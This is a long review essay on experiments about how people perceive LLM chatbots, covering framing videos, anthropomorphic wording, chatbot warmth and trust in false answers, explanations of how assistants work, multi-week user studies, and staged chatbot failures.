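In November 2024, Chen, Dharmasiri and colleagues showed US adults without specialist knowledge of AI one of three videos about LLMs, each less than five minutes long (*Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, 2025). The "machine" video explained that an LLM writes by predicting the next most probable word. The "tool" video covered uses such as summarising text and brainstorming, and the "companion" video presented LLMs as social partners that might be able to connect with people. All three had the same narrator, introduction and conclusion, and briefly explained how LLMs learn from data. A fourth group watched no video.

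All 470 participants then rated, from 1 to 7, how much they thought LLMs had each of 40 mental capacities, such as remembering things, having intentions or feeling tired. Chen and colleagues sorted these capacities into three categories using a statistical analysis of the answers.

| Capacities | Average after the companion video | Average in the other three groups |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive | 5.00 | 4.47 |
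| Emotional | 2.15 | 1.62 |
| Physiological | 1.14 | 1.12 |

The companion video raised ratings of cognitive and emotional capacities by about half a point each. The effect remained when the researchers excluded the five capacities mentioned in the video, so viewers did more than repeat what they had heard.

The machine video did not lower the ratings. Emotional ratings were already close to the bottom of the scale, so they had almost no room to fall. Cognitive ratings had plenty of room, but it isn't obvious that they should have fallen. Someone who learns that an LLM predicts the next word can still reasonably say that it remembers things, since a chatbot uses earlier parts of a conversation. The survey had no correct answers, so it can't show whether the machine video made anyone's beliefs more accurate.

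People who had seen the machine or tool video were more confident that they could get an LLM to do what they wanted than people who had seen no video (5.15 and 5.39, against 4.70). The machine group also felt more positive about LLMs than the no-video group. People who had seen the tool video trusted LLM output more than people who had seen the companion video (4.77 against 4.31), even though the companion video made LLMs seem most like a mind.

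In August 2025 Chen and colleagues repeated the experiment with 604 new participants and ten of the 40 capacities. The companion video had much the same effect as before. Overall ratings of cognitive capacities were lower than in 2024 (5.22 compared with 5.58 for the same ten capacities), while emotional ratings hardly changed.

Growing familiarity with LLMs may explain the fall, as the researchers suggest. But the two studies used different people and screened them differently, the first by how much they said they knew about AI and the second by how much they said they used LLMs. The fall also seems to conflict with the rise in human-like metaphors between 2023 and 2024, but that rise came earlier, and a person can compare AI to a teacher without thinking it has a good memory.

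### Whether the videos changed which answers people accepted

The 2025 participants also answered eight difficult factual questions with help from "Theta", a fictitious LLM whose replies the researchers had prepared using GPT-4o. Each participant saw four right answers and four wrong ones, and two in each group contradicted themselves. For example, one version of the reply about the sunken city of Port Royal said that people can scuba dive there, then mentioned a complete ban on diving at the site.

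Participants gave the same answer as Theta about 75 percent of the time, and the four groups were within about two points of one another. The companion group rated LLMs' mental capacities higher but didn't reliably accept more of Theta's answers. This fits the earlier finding by Colombatto and colleagues that people who rated ChatGPT as more conscious did not follow its advice more often.

The machine video made a difference only when Theta contradicted itself. In those cases, the machine group agreed with Theta 57 percent of the time, compared with about 64 percent in the other groups. Each person saw four such answers, so the machine group accepted about one fewer answer for every three or four people. Half of the inconsistent answers reached the right conclusion, so people who rejected more of them were more cautious but not necessarily more accurate.

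Some people rated LLMs' mental capacities before working with Theta's answers, and others did so afterwards. In the companion group, cognitive ratings averaged 5.83 among people who rated before and 5.41 among those who rated after. In the tool group, the averages were 5.33 and 4.79. Across all four groups together, ratings made before and after did not differ reliably.

Chen and colleagues take this as a sign that using an LLM's answers can weaken the effect of a description. The evidence is thin because the analysis was exploratory, it compared different people rather than the same people before and after, and the p-values for the two groups (0.042 and 0.015) could easily occur by chance when researchers look at several groups. Even if the drop is real, it may have little to do with becoming familiar with LLMs. Participants had just seen Theta contradict itself in half of its answers, which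 would lower anyone's opinion of its reasoning.

### The same articles in different words

The companion video made claims about what LLMs can do, so it can't show whether human-sounding words alone would have an effect. Critics of AI journalism often worry about such words, for example when a reporter writes that a model "thinks" or "decides".

*Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether describing AI in human terms changes how people see it. Between January and May 2026, 815 US participants with no computer science background answered similar questions about AI before and after reading seven or eight pages of excerpts from published articles. The articles were about either LLMs or recommendation systems, such as the one that suggests films on Netflix, and the researchers had edited each set into two versions. In one article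 on LLMs, the first version said that nobody fully understands "how they think and make the decisions they do", while the second said that nobody fully understands "the mechanisms behind them".

The questions covered 13 outcomes, including who is responsible when AI causes harm, whether people could lose control of it, and whether it will replace doctors and teachers. To measure evidence for *no* effect, which an ordinary significance test can't provide, Hou and colleagues calculated Bayes factors:

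BF₀₁ = p(data | wording has no effect) / p(data | wording has an effect).

A value of 5 means that the results are five times more probable if the wording makes no difference than if it does. The researchers counted values above 3 as moderate evidence for no effect and values between 1/3 and 3 as inconclusive.

With both technologies combined, 12 of the 13 outcomes gave evidence for no effect, with Bayes factors between about 4 and 9. The exception was whether AI will become as good as human teachers, with a Bayes factor of 1.8. For LLMs alone, seven outcomes gave evidence for no effect and six were inconclusive. For example, opinions of AI's impact on society rose by 0.13 points on a five-point scale after the human-sounding LLM articles, and by the same amount after the others.

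A fifth group of 97 people read articles warning of catastrophic risks from AI. Their opinion of AI's impact on society fell by 0.40 points, and they became less confident that testing can make AI safe. People can therefore change their minds about at least some things in a single session, so stubbornness doesn't explain why the wording had no effect.

The evidence against small effects is weaker. To calculate a Bayes factor, Hou and colleagues had to choose how large an effect to expect if there was one. They chose an eighth of the scale, or half a point on a five-point scale. When they halved that figure as a check, only two of the 13 LLM outcomes still counted as evidence for no effect, and the rest were inconclusive. They say a small effect could matter if people encounter such language every day.

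The experiment also didn't directly measure whether people think LLMs have minds, so it doesn't contradict the results with the companion video. The closest outcome was how much responsibility people assigned to the AI system itself when something went wrong, and the wording had no detectable effect on this. In a separate writing task, people described a conversation between a person and a chatbot, and used human terms for it about equally often whichever version of the LLM articles they had read. This evidence suggests that what an article claims about AI matters more than whether its verbs sound human.

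### How the chatbot itself talks

People see descriptions of a chatbot only occasionally, but they encounter its conversational style in every reply. In *Chat but Verify*, Liao and Sundar varied this style in an experiment with 477 people. According to a Penn State University article, *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026), participants believed they were helping to test a new AI health assistant. Each chose a question from a list and received false information in either a very conversational or a less conversational style. One false claim was that ginger can be more effective than chemotherapy in treating cancer.

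People found the false information more credible when the assistant's style was more conversational. Liao and Sundar explain this with what they call the negative machine heuristic, the belief that machines are mechanical and can't make subjective judgments or detect emotions. The conversational style weakened that belief, and people with a weaker belief trusted the assistant more.

The original theory of the machine heuristic allowed for the opposite result, that a chatty style would make people more careful about facts. Perhaps people want judgment and sympathy from a health adviser as well as precision. If so, the chatty style removed a reason to doubt the chatbot.

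It is less certain that the weakened belief caused the trust. In a conference abstract about the same 477 people, Liao and Sundar instead linked the trust to a stronger sense of social presence, the feeling of being with someone. Both explanations could be right. The experiment is better evidence that style raises trust than of why it does, because the researchers assigned the style at random but could only measure the beliefs that came with it.

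Liao and Sundar also tested three ways of encouraging people to check the information. Some participants saw a small icon warning that it might be incorrect, some had to click a verification button to continue, and some could choose whether to click the button. A fourth group had none of these features. The icon alone did not lower trust, which fell only among people who clicked a button. Nearly half of those who had the choice decided to check.

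People who choose to check may have been more suspicious from the start, so checking may not be what lowered their trust. The compulsory button avoids this problem because everyone who saw it had to click. In the conference abstract, Liao and Sundar also report that checking weakened the more general belief that machines are objective and accurate, so the effect may go beyond the one false answer.

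A second experiment on style let people check a chatbot's answers however they liked. In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) gave 199 people six hard multiple-choice questions, along with answers from a GPT-4.1 chatbot, half of which were wrong. A warm version of the chatbot gave the same answers as a neutral one, but added emojis, emotional words and the opening "Amazing question!" Participants could search the web or use other chatbots, and a browser extension recorded which pages they visited.

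When the chatbot was wrong, the odds that a participant chose its answer were about twice as high with the warm version. The increase was almost as large when the chatbot was right, though it narrowly missed statistical significance. Yazan and colleagues emphasise the first result, but warmth seems to make people agree with the chatbot more in general, not just when it is wrong. Warmth didn't reliably make participants less accurate on the questions the chatbot got wrong. Each question had four options, so people who rejected the chatbot's wrong answer could still choose another wrong one.

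Whether people checked the chatbot's answers depended mostly on the person. Of the 199 participants, 82 visited ordinary websites for all six questions and 63 for none. People who trusted chatbots more were less likely to check, while the chatbot's warmth and the correctness of its answer made no detectable difference. If that is typical, the people who use an optional verification button will mostly be those who would have checked anyway.

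Participants' opinion of the chatbot's abilities also predicted their agreement with it more strongly than its warmth did. They were much less likely to choose its answer if they thought the question was difficult for a chatbot. However, they gave this opinion after choosing, so some of them may have been justifying their choice.

### Does explaining the mechanism correct people's beliefs?

Explaining how chatbots work might correct people's misunderstandings, and Chen and colleagues suggest that short videos like their machine and tool versions could help educate the public. An explanation will make people more careful only if they understand it, revise their beliefs because of it, and then act on the revised beliefs, and they may fail at any of these steps.

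*From Use to Oversight* (Rismani, Blodgett and colleagues, 2026) tested whether explaining how an AI writing assistant works changes how people use it. The researchers asked 48 people with little knowledge of such assistants to write a cover letter using one that ran on an older OpenAI model, GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct. Half first watched a four-minute video on how to use the assistant. The other half watched a nine-minute video that contained the same material and also explained how the assistant produces its suggestions. Everyone then had up to 20 minutes to write. The researchers deliberately put a spelling or grammar mistake in two of every five suggestions.

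The people who had watched the longer video did better on a short test of how the assistant worked. But their letters contained more language errors per word (d = 0.67, or about two-thirds of a standard deviation), and they had accepted more faulty suggestions relative to the length of their letters. They also found the assistant easier to use (d = 0.60), though this difference was no longer significant after correcting for the five ratings compared. The groups did not differ detectably in how often they asked for suggestions or edited them, how much control they felt they had, or how well the letters read apart from the errors.

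Rismani and colleagues suggest, cautiously, that people who felt they understood the assistant trusted it too much. There are several other possibilities:

- Only ten of the 24 people in the longer-video group were native English speakers, compared with 16 in the other group. The researchers found no sign that this affected which faulty suggestions people accepted, but a sample of 48 could easily miss such an effect, and they didn't report the same check for errors in the finished letters.
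- In the researchers' own pilot, with eight people, the result went the other way. Faulty suggestions made up 11 percent of those accepted after the longer video and 22 percent after the shorter one.
- The longer video may have tired people. Those who watched it did worse on a very easy test item, which stated that the assistant does not rely on AI. The researchers think some of them misread it, perhaps partly because of the video's length. People who misread a test item might also miss a spelling mistake.

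The content of the explanation may matter too. The longer video told viewers that the assistant filters its suggestions before displaying them, so they could reasonably have assumed that bad suggestions had already been removed. The filter did remove duplicates and blocked content, but not spelling mistakes. The machine video explained that an LLM picks probable next words, which gives people a reason to expect that a fluent answer might contradict itself, and its viewers were more wary of contradictions. An explanation may therefore help most when it tells people which mistakes to look for. Neither experiment tested this idea, and the two differ in many other ways.

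These results support only a modest version of the proposal. A few minutes of explanation can teach people facts about a system and make them feel more confident using it, but there is no good evidence that it makes them more careful overall. Rismani and colleagues conclude that designers should put more effort into features that help people judge a suggestion's quality, and less into detailed explanations.

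Explaining next-word prediction should most directly correct the belief that an AI looks up its answers in a database, but neither experiment tested that belief. Someone could give it up completely after watching the machine video and still give the same ratings for memory and intentions. Researchers could test for this change by asking people the Searchlight poll's question before and after the video.

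Chen and colleagues also measured beliefs in the same session as the brief video, so they could not tell whether the half-point rise after the companion version would last until the next day, or grow if people saw similar messages every week. The video's point of view was obvious, so some participants may also have given the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

The experiments tested explanations and conversational styles separately, so they can't show which has more influence when a person encounters both. Outside an experiment, a person who has watched an explanation goes back, perhaps several times a day, to a chatbot that talks in a friendly first-person style.

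## Studies that follow the same users over weeks

Most studies of what people believe about chatbots question each person only once. Someone who talks to ChatGPT every day may see it differently after a month, and the surest way to find out is to ask the same person again. A few research groups have done this, over five days to four weeks.

### What repeated measurement adds

The rise in human-like metaphors between 2023 and 2024 came from a new sample each month, so nobody can tell which people, if any, changed their minds. Researchers who return to the same people can describe each person's ratings with a separate line:

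rating = *a* + *b* × *t* + noise,

where *t* counts the sessions or weeks, *a* is the person's starting level, and *b* is how fast the rating rises or falls. A survey taken once can't separate *a* from *b*, so the 2023 finding that frequent users rated ChatGPT as more conscious could reflect either.

Researchers who survey the same users repeatedly also need a comparison group to establish what caused a change. Ratings may rise because of something in the news, or because people answer differently once they know the questions.

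Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Long-term Measurements*, point out other weaknesses. People who agree to chat on a schedule may be unusual, and they may chat differently when they know researchers are logging the conversation. Some also drop out. If the disappointed ones leave, the average opinion goes up even though nobody has changed their mind.

### Ten sessions with one system

*Not Just Novelty* (Long, Gero and Chilton, 2024) followed 12 computer science researchers, mostly PhD students, for three weeks in August and September 2023. A thirteenth dropped out after the first day. On ten occasions, each of the 12 used a system built on GPT-4 to write the opening of a Twitter thread about a technical topic. The system divided the job into seven steps and offered suggestions that the user could accept, edit or replace.

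After each session, participants described the system by choosing one or more roles from a list. They completed 118 surveys across the 120 sessions, choosing "tool" in 91 percent of the surveys, "content generator" in 85 percent and "co-pilot" in 44 percent.

Long and colleagues then compared each person's sessions before and after they felt familiar with the system, which took a little over four sessions on average. The share choosing "tool" fell from 93 to 86 percent and the share choosing "collaborator" rose from 30 to 41 percent, but neither change was statistically significant. With only 12 people, the study could easily have missed a real shift of that size, so it is better evidence against a large change than against a small one.

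The researchers conclude that users' mental models stayed much the same, though in Norman's sense of the term I would say they improved. Participants went on calling the system a tool, but they reported that they came to understand how the steps fitted together, could anticipate what the system would produce, and knew which steps to skip.

They also found it more useful, with ratings rising from 5.47 to 6.32 out of 7. Their average sense of owning the finished text rose too, from 4.28 to 5.21, but individuals differed. Four people put in more work over time and felt more ownership, while four others handed over more of the work and felt less. One of the second group said he had become "more like a human reviewer".

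### From one chatbot to the next

Most people who try a new chatbot have already used another one. *How AI Companionship Develops* (Hwang, Li and colleagues, 2025) examined what they bring with them by recruiting people who already used the companion apps Replika or Character.AI. Participants first rated their own companion on 22 measures. They then talked once a week for four weeks to Study Bot, a plain chatbot that ran on GPT-4.1, and rated it on the same measures after each session. The number of participants fell from 110 in the first week to 95, 91 and then 84.

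The table shows how many points lower participants rated Study Bot than their own companion on seven-point scales. "Agency" covers abilities such as planning and thinking, and "experience" covers abilities such as feeling pain or joy.

| Rating | Week 1 | Week 2 | Week 3 | Week 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-likeness | 0.13 | 0.67 | 0.35 | 0.27 |
| Intelligence | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.48 | 0.24 |
| Agency | 0.15 | 0.55 | 0.33 | 0.27 |
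| Experience | 0.77 | 0.88 | 0.80 | 0.90 |

After one conversation, people rated Study Bot about as intelligent and human-like as the companion they already had. On every measure, those who rated their own companion highly also tended to rate Study Bot highly. Hwang and colleagues call this a carry-over effect. A first conversation gives people little information about a new chatbot, so they may judge it partly by what they know from another one.

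In the second week, the gap widened significantly on 16 of the 22 measures, presumably because participants had begun to notice how Study Bot differed from their companion. In weeks three and four, the gap narrowed on most measures but not on experience, and participants never credited Study Bot with as much capacity to feel as their own companion.

Drop-out can't account for much of the recovery in intelligence ratings between weeks two and four. To explain all of it, the 11 people who left in between would have had to rate Study Bot about five points below their own companion, when the largest possible difference is six. A more plausible explanation is that the chatbot itself changed. From the second session onwards, Study Bot received the text of earlier conversations, so by week four it had much more to refer to.

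Hwang and colleagues say that 16 measures "converged" within the study, but they mean that the gap had started to close. They fitted a curve to it,

gap = β₀ + β₁*t* + β₂*t*²,

and estimated that most of these measures would reach equality after two to four more sessions. A curve with three adjustable numbers fits four weekly averages easily, so that is little reason to trust it beyond them. If it continued, people would soon be rating Study Bot far above the companion they had chosen for themselves.

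It is also unclear how much people's views of one chatbot carried over to the other. Some people more readily see a mind in any machine, and some give high ratings to everything. Either tendency would make the two sets of ratings agree. The same doubt applies to the 2024 survey in which users of companion apps tended to rate ChatGPT as more conscious. A clearer test would randomly assign people to use one kind of chatbot and then ask them about others.

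### A friendlier chatbot for a month

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) came close to running that test in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. Between April and June 2025, they randomly assigned UK adults to versions of the model Llama-3.1-70B that differed in how much they behaved like a friend. Participants talked to their version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks, about either personal matters or UK politics. Of the 2,028 people who signed up, 1,996 had at least one conversation and 1,820 completed the final session.

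To make the versions, the researchers found a direction in the model's internal activity that corresponds to seeking a relationship with the user. They then added a multiple of it while the model was running:

new activity = old activity + λ × direction.

The model behaves as usual when λ is 0. A positive λ makes it warmer and more personal, so that it jokes and claims to have feelings, while a negative λ makes it cold and formal. It is harder for users to talk the model out of a style set this way than out of one set by written instructions.

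Every Friday, participants rated their chatbot on a scale from 0, "more like a tool", to 100, "more like a friend". On average, they stayed on the tool side. Those with a relationship-seeking version placed it about 14 points closer to "friend" than those with a relationship-avoiding one, and there was no significant change over the four weeks. Participants gave their first rating after five conversations, so their views may well have already changed during the first week.

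Users' sense that the chatbot understood them fell by 1.7 points a week across all versions, and faster for the friendlier ones. This measure combined feeling connected, feeling understood and feeling that the chatbot knew what they were thinking. Users also rated the friendlier versions as more engaging, but the gap shrank from 11 points in the first conversation to 4 in the twentieth.

At the end of the month, Kirk and colleagues asked participants about AI assistants in general. People who had used a relationship-seeking version scored about 5 points higher on a 100-point measure of belief that AI assistants really are conscious and have feelings, though most participants still thought this was false. Random assignment makes this stronger evidence of carry-over than the companionship study, because the two groups should have started with similar ways of thinking. However, after a month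 with one chatbot, participants may have been thinking mainly of that one when they answered a question about all of them.

In a separate study, 1,506 people had a single session with one of the versions, and about 87 percent returned about a month later to answer the same questions. The friendlier versions made no detectable difference to beliefs about consciousness. Kirk and colleagues take this as a sign that the belief spreads from one AI system to others only with repeated contact. But the single session might have had an effect that wore off during the month without contact. A survey on the day of the session would have helped to distinguish between these explanations.

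### Five days of advice from a chatbot that knows its user

Many chatbots now keep notes on their users. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) tested whether this changes how people see the chatbots. Participants asked a chatbot for relationship advice for 15 to 20 minutes a day on five consecutive days. One group's chatbot received summaries of their earlier conversations, another's received a profile based on a long questionnaire, and a third's received no personal information. Of the 1,107 people who completed the first session, 999 completed all five, and the analysis covers 992 of them.

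Over the five days, participants came to rate the chatbot as more competent and useful, and to feel closer to it. These ratings rose by about 0.15 points per session, or roughly 0.6 points in total, at much the same rate in all three groups. Participants in the two personalised groups clearly noticed that the chatbot had information about them, but didn't feel closer to it than the others did.

It is less certain that the conversations caused the rise. Every group talked to a chatbot, so we don't know how ratings would have changed without those conversations. The topic also changed each day, and the analysis leaves out people who quit. Still, the result shows why a comparison group matters. If Akbulut and colleagues had tested only the chatbot with a memory, they might have credited the memory with the growing closeness.

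Personalisation did affect some other things:

- After the first session, both personalised groups were less inclined to take the chatbot's advice than the group without personalisation. The questionnaire group made up about half of the difference by the fifth day.
- People whose chatbot remembered earlier conversations increased the amount they disclosed about themselves faster than the other groups, according to a count of disclosures in their messages. They didn't describe their conversations as any more intimate.
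- Both personalised groups ended the study less willing than the third group to say that asking chatbots for advice is acceptable.
- Comfort with asking other people for advice fell in the memory group and the group without personalisation. The questionnaire group stayed about as comfortable as before with asking friends and experts, though only the difference for experts was statistically reliable.

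The first of these effects can't come from memory alone, because in the first session the memory group's chatbot had nothing to remember. But it had instructions on how to personalise its replies, and Akbulut and colleagues suggest that these may explain the effect.

They suggest the last effect occurred because a chatbot working from a questionnaire seems more like a machine, so people are less likely to treat it as a substitute for a human adviser. That is possible, but the groups felt equally close to their chatbots and found them equally friendly, which gives the idea little support.

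Kirk and colleagues also gave half of their participants a chatbot with a memory. The memory moved the tool-or-friend rating about 3 points towards "friend" and made AI seem somewhat more conscious. Both studies suggest that a chatbot's memory of users changes their view of it less than companies or critics might expect.

### Who comes to see a chatbot as human-like

In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) tested what the three-factor theory of anthropomorphism predicts about lonely people by measuring participants' social needs before they used the chatbot. They randomly assigned 183 people to spend at least ten minutes a day for 21 days either chatting with Replika or playing word games such as Wordle. Of these, 155 finished, 78 in the chatbot group and 77 in the games group.

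A wish for company predicted how human-like people later found Replika (a correlation of 0.40), but loneliness on the first day didn't (0.03). The researchers measured this wish with three statements about the present moment, such as wanting or needing someone to talk to "right now". Loneliness and a wish for company don't always go together. Someone who has been lonely for years may have given up on company, while someone with plenty of friends may badly want to talk this evening. This evidence favors defining the theory's third condition as a wish for connection rather than a lack of it.

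People in the other group also attributed some human qualities to the word games, but how much they did so had no detectable relation to how much they wanted company. This makes it less likely that people who want company just give higher ratings to everything.

People's existing views of AI also mattered. Those who started with a more positive view of AI, or who believed that AI systems can plan and act, tended to find Replika more human-like. Part of what looks like a response to a particular chatbot therefore existed before the first message, and the same may be true of Study Bot.

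People who saw Replika as more human-like also reported that it had affected their social life more (a correlation of 0.52), mostly for the better. Guingrich and Graziano propose that wanting company leads people to see the chatbot as human-like, which in turn makes it affect how they deal with other people. They estimate that seeing the chatbot as human-like accounts for 57 percent of the relation between wanting company and reported social impact.

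The evidence for the second half of the chain is weak. The researchers assigned people to a chatbot or a game, but they couldn't assign anyone to see Replika as human-like. People who saw it as more human-like also reported more benefit to their social lives, but they might simply have enjoyed using it and rated it higher on both. A separate questionnaire on social health, covering friendships, family and belonging, showed no relation to how human-like people found Replika. The chatbot group's social health also didn't differ from that of the games group.

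### Steady labels and moving impressions

Guingrich and Graziano report which people saw Replika as human-like at each point, but not whether people overall came to see it as more or less human-like. The other four studies do report changes.

| Study | Began | Finished | Contact | What stayed much the same | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long and colleagues | 13 | 12 | 10 sessions in three weeks | Role labels, mostly "tool" | Usefulness rose |
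| Hwang and colleagues | 110 | 84 | 4 weekly sessions | Low ratings for capacity to feel | Intelligence and human-likeness fell, then partly recovered |
| Kirk and colleagues | 1,996 | 1,820 | 20 conversations in four weeks | Tool-or-friend rating | Feeling understood fell |
| Akbulut and colleagues | 1,107 | 999 | 5 daily sessions | Appropriateness of replies | Closeness, competence and usefulness rose |

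A label can stay the same while impressions change because it records only large differences. Someone whose rating of a system's competence rises from 4 to 5 out of 7 can still choose "tool" to describe it. "Tool" also describes what someone uses the system for rather than what they think of it, and a tool can become more pleasant or reliable without becoming anything else.

In the month-long UK trial, people rated the chatbot as a tool or friend on a scale from 0 to 100, which was fine enough to show small changes. Their ratings stayed level even as they felt less and less understood, so coarse labels aren't the whole explanation. People seem to decide fairly early what role a chatbot plays for them, then keep revising their opinion of how well it plays that role. The early decision still depends on the chatbot, since people rated the friendlier versions closer to "friend" from the start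 and continued to do so.

The two largest studies seem to conflict on whether people warm to a chatbot over time. Feelings of closeness rose over five days in one, while feeling understood declined over four weeks in the other, a UK trial. Both results could be right, because closeness may grow during the first few conversations and fade later. The five-day study ended after the fifth conversation, and the UK trial took its first weekly rating at about the same point. The studies also used different questions, topics and models, any of which could explain the difference. Measuring closeness after every conversation for a month could show whether it rises and then fades.

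### What researchers have not yet followed

None of these studies began when people first used a chatbot. The companionship study required participants to have an AI companion already, and 11 of the 12 researchers in the workflow study had used LLMs before. These participants had already formed any beliefs that develop in the first few days of use.

The studies are also short. The longest that Guingrich and Graziano describe followed 28 Replika users for 12 weeks, and some of them had already been using the app for up to eight weeks when it began. Nobody has followed people from their first conversation through several years of ordinary use, during which companies replace the model, add search or memory, and change how the chatbot talks. When long-term users describe in interviews how they learned to tolerate errors, they are relying on their memory of how they used to feel.

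The biggest gap in these studies is that none of them repeatedly asked users where a chatbot's answers come from. All five asked what a chatbot is like, what role it plays or how good it is. Regular users in the Searchlight poll were about as likely as everyone else to think that a chatbot looks up its answers in a database. That suggests use alone doesn't correct the belief, but a single poll can't rule out that some users give it up while others adopt it. Researchers could find out by asking new users the same question in their first week and again every few months.

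## Staged failures: what users conclude when a chatbot misbehaves in front of them

The long-term studies followed people through fairly routine use. Other researchers have staged chatbot failures and then questioned users about them. These researchers know exactly what the chatbot wrote without relying on anyone's memory. The failures range from complete nonsense to a fluent reply that steers the user towards a product.

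### A reply that makes no sense

Rapp, Di Lodovico and Di Caro (2025), in *How do people react to ChatGPT's unpredictable behavior?*, asked 20 people to use ChatGPT 3.5 and experience "nonsensical hallucinations", and interviewed them about it. The paper uses this term for unpredictable, meaningless replies to a user's request. Such replies are hard to overlook, unlike an invented book title, which can pass for a real one.

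Because a chatbot builds each reply on the tokens it has already produced, one odd choice can make further odd choices more likely.

Participants who had a computer science background, or who had already used LLMs consistently, interpreted the nonsense as an error, while novices thought ChatGPT was acting on its own.

The replies also abruptly changed how participants saw ChatGPT. It had seemed soothing and polite, but now it seemed either an obscure and unfamiliar "alien" or a human-like being that might be hostile to humankind. Rapp and colleagues also describe unsettling feelings, which they think may reveal an underlying fear of AI.

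Users who see a hostile being still hold the communicator picture, since they continue to believe in a mind and change only the motives they attribute to it. The alien is harder to place. *The roles of cognitive dissonance and normative reasoning in attributions of minds*, an article about robots, points out that people who attribute goals and intentions to something also expect it to be rational and consistent. Meaningless text violates that expectation, so users who still believe in a mind may suppose that it is alien, meaning roughly that it works in a way no human could follow.

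This fits Waytz and colleagues' finding that unpredictability makes people more likely to see a mind in a machine. But it doesn't test that idea, because nobody in the study received only sensible replies for comparison. The interviews may also have encouraged dramatic answers, since few people have a considered view of what ChatGPT is until someone asks.

"Error" and "acting on its own" each describe the mechanism only partly. The reply was an error because it failed to do what the user wanted, but no part of the system has to break to produce such a reply, since the same process generates both sense and nonsense. The novices were also partly right, since presumably nobody at OpenAI had decided on that reply or written a rule that called for it. They went beyond the evidence only if they concluded that ChatGPT had chosen it.

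Such breakdowns also happen outside experiments. In February 2024, users flooded a Reddit forum with reports that ChatGPT was "having a stroke", "going insane" or "rambling", according to Ars Technica's *ChatGPT goes temporarily "insane" with unexpected outputs, spooking users* (2024). OpenAI acknowledged the problem and began working on a fix. People don't choose to have a stroke, so these users were describing a malfunction in human terms. A researcher would have had trouble sorting their comments into "error" and "autonomous act".

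Rapp and colleagues had only 20 participants, so they can show that both readings exist and tend to go with different experience, but not how common either is. The setting also matters, because someone watching ChatGPT fail alongside researchers has time to wonder what it is, while someone who gets the same reply ten minutes before a deadline may just open a new chat. The researchers did not follow up with participants, so the impression of ChatGPT as an alien may have lasted for months or less than a day. GPT-3.5 is also long obsolete, and people who first use a chatbot today have probably heard far more about AI than the novices in this study had.

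### Why some people saw only an error

Ammari, Chen and colleagues (2025) offer an explanation for the split in *How students (really) use ChatGPT*. They see the real breakdown as "the absence of a model that can absorb" the strange reply, rather than the reply itself. A programmer has seen plenty of software print garbage, so one more case doesn't change what they think ChatGPT is. A novice who has known it only as a fluent, polite assistant doesn't have that experience to draw on, so they have to take the strange reply as a sign of what the assistant itself is like.

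A made-up example shows how two sensible people could end up so far apart. Suppose a novice thinks there is a 95 percent chance that ChatGPT is a polite helper and a 5 percent chance that it is something stranger. The novice expects a polite helper to produce nonsense once in 1,000 replies, and the stranger thing to do so once in ten. After one nonsensical reply, Bayes' rule puts the chance of something stranger at

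(0.05 × 0.1) / (0.05 × 0.1 + 0.95 × 0.001) ≈ 0.84.

An expert considers a third possibility, that ChatGPT is unreliable software that produces nonsense once in 50 replies, and gives it a 90 percent chance. The other two share the remaining 10 percent in the same proportion as before. After the same reply, the expert is about 97 percent sure that ChatGPT is unreliable software and gives something stranger only about a 3 percent chance. Both people reasoned correctly from their prior beliefs, but only the novice changed their mind about what ChatGPT is.

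A more mundane explanation is that experts have a word for the chatbot's misbehavior. Someone who has learned to say "error" or "hallucination" will say it when an interviewer asks, but may be just as startled as everyone else. Computer scientists also know which answer people expect of them.

There is some evidence against this. In Ammari and colleagues' summary of the study, the people who interpreted the behavior as an error carried on, while the novices found it uncanny and came to fear AI in general. If that is right, the groups differed in how they reacted as well as in their vocabulary. The word "hallucination" is also unlikely to calm anyone. Some people in the Searchlight poll thought it meant that an AI forms images in its mind, which is closer to the novices' interpretation than to the experts'.

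Rapp and colleagues also found that people whose only qualification was consistent chatbot use saw nonsense as an error. The Searchlight poll suggests that such use teaches people little about how chatbots work, so people probably don't need to know about next-word prediction to interpret nonsense this way. They may only need to have seen chatbots fail before. This favours the idea that people fit the event into a model they already have, as long as "model" means an expectation that chatbots sometimes break down and not an understanding of why.

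However, participants were not assigned to be experts or novices, and people who choose to study computing may have been less inclined to see minds in machines to begin with. A better test would take only novices, teach some of them the word, show others a few examples of nonsensical replies, and then stage a failure for everyone. If seeing examples matters more than knowing the word, the people who saw them should change their expectations least, but the two groups should react alike if knowing the word is enough.

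People who know how a chatbot works can still feel that it makes its own choices. Feng, Xiao and Shen (2026), in *A Life of Its Own*, interviewed ten people who had built or modified their own AI companions, for example by adding a memory or a timer that wakes the companion while the user is away. They understood these mechanisms and regarded the wake-up as their own work, but they still felt that the companion decided what to do next.

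Feng and colleagues' participants were unusual users. All ten were women, nine described a companion as a romantic partner, and the researchers had recruited them because they had lasting relationships with their companions. Six had no programming experience before they started. They were also mostly explaining behaviour they valued, and it is easier to credit a partner with that than with gibberish. Even so, they show that knowing how a system works gives people another explanation, which they don't have to use. The timer explains why the companion wrote at three o'clock, but not why it wrote that particular message, which participants saw as the companion's choice.

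### Ordinary mistakes, and who caused them

Most chatbot mistakes are less dramatic and are written in fluent English. In *Who's Sorry Now*, Ashktorab, Buccella and colleagues (2025) studied three such mistakes in an online experiment. The 162 participants read short conversations between a chatbot and a fictional user called Alice.

In one conversation, the chatbot gave the wrong time for Alice's reservation, apparently because of a time zone. In another, she said she liked problem-solving and working in teams, and the chatbot suggested nursing or teaching. She asked whether it would have said the same to a boy. In the third, it gave her a reference to an article that didn't exist. Each time, Alice pointed out the problem, and the chatbot apologised and corrected it.

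Participants also wrote down how they would react to each mistake. The researchers sorted these comments into categories, four of which are explanations of what caused the mistake.

| Cause of the mistake | Wrong time | Gender bias | Invented reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user's own input or behaviour | 12% | 10% | 4% |
| Missing or outdated knowledge | 11% | – | – |
| How people programmed it | – | 12% | – |
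| Flaws in the training data | – | 9% | – |

*A dash means that the researchers report no share for that category.*

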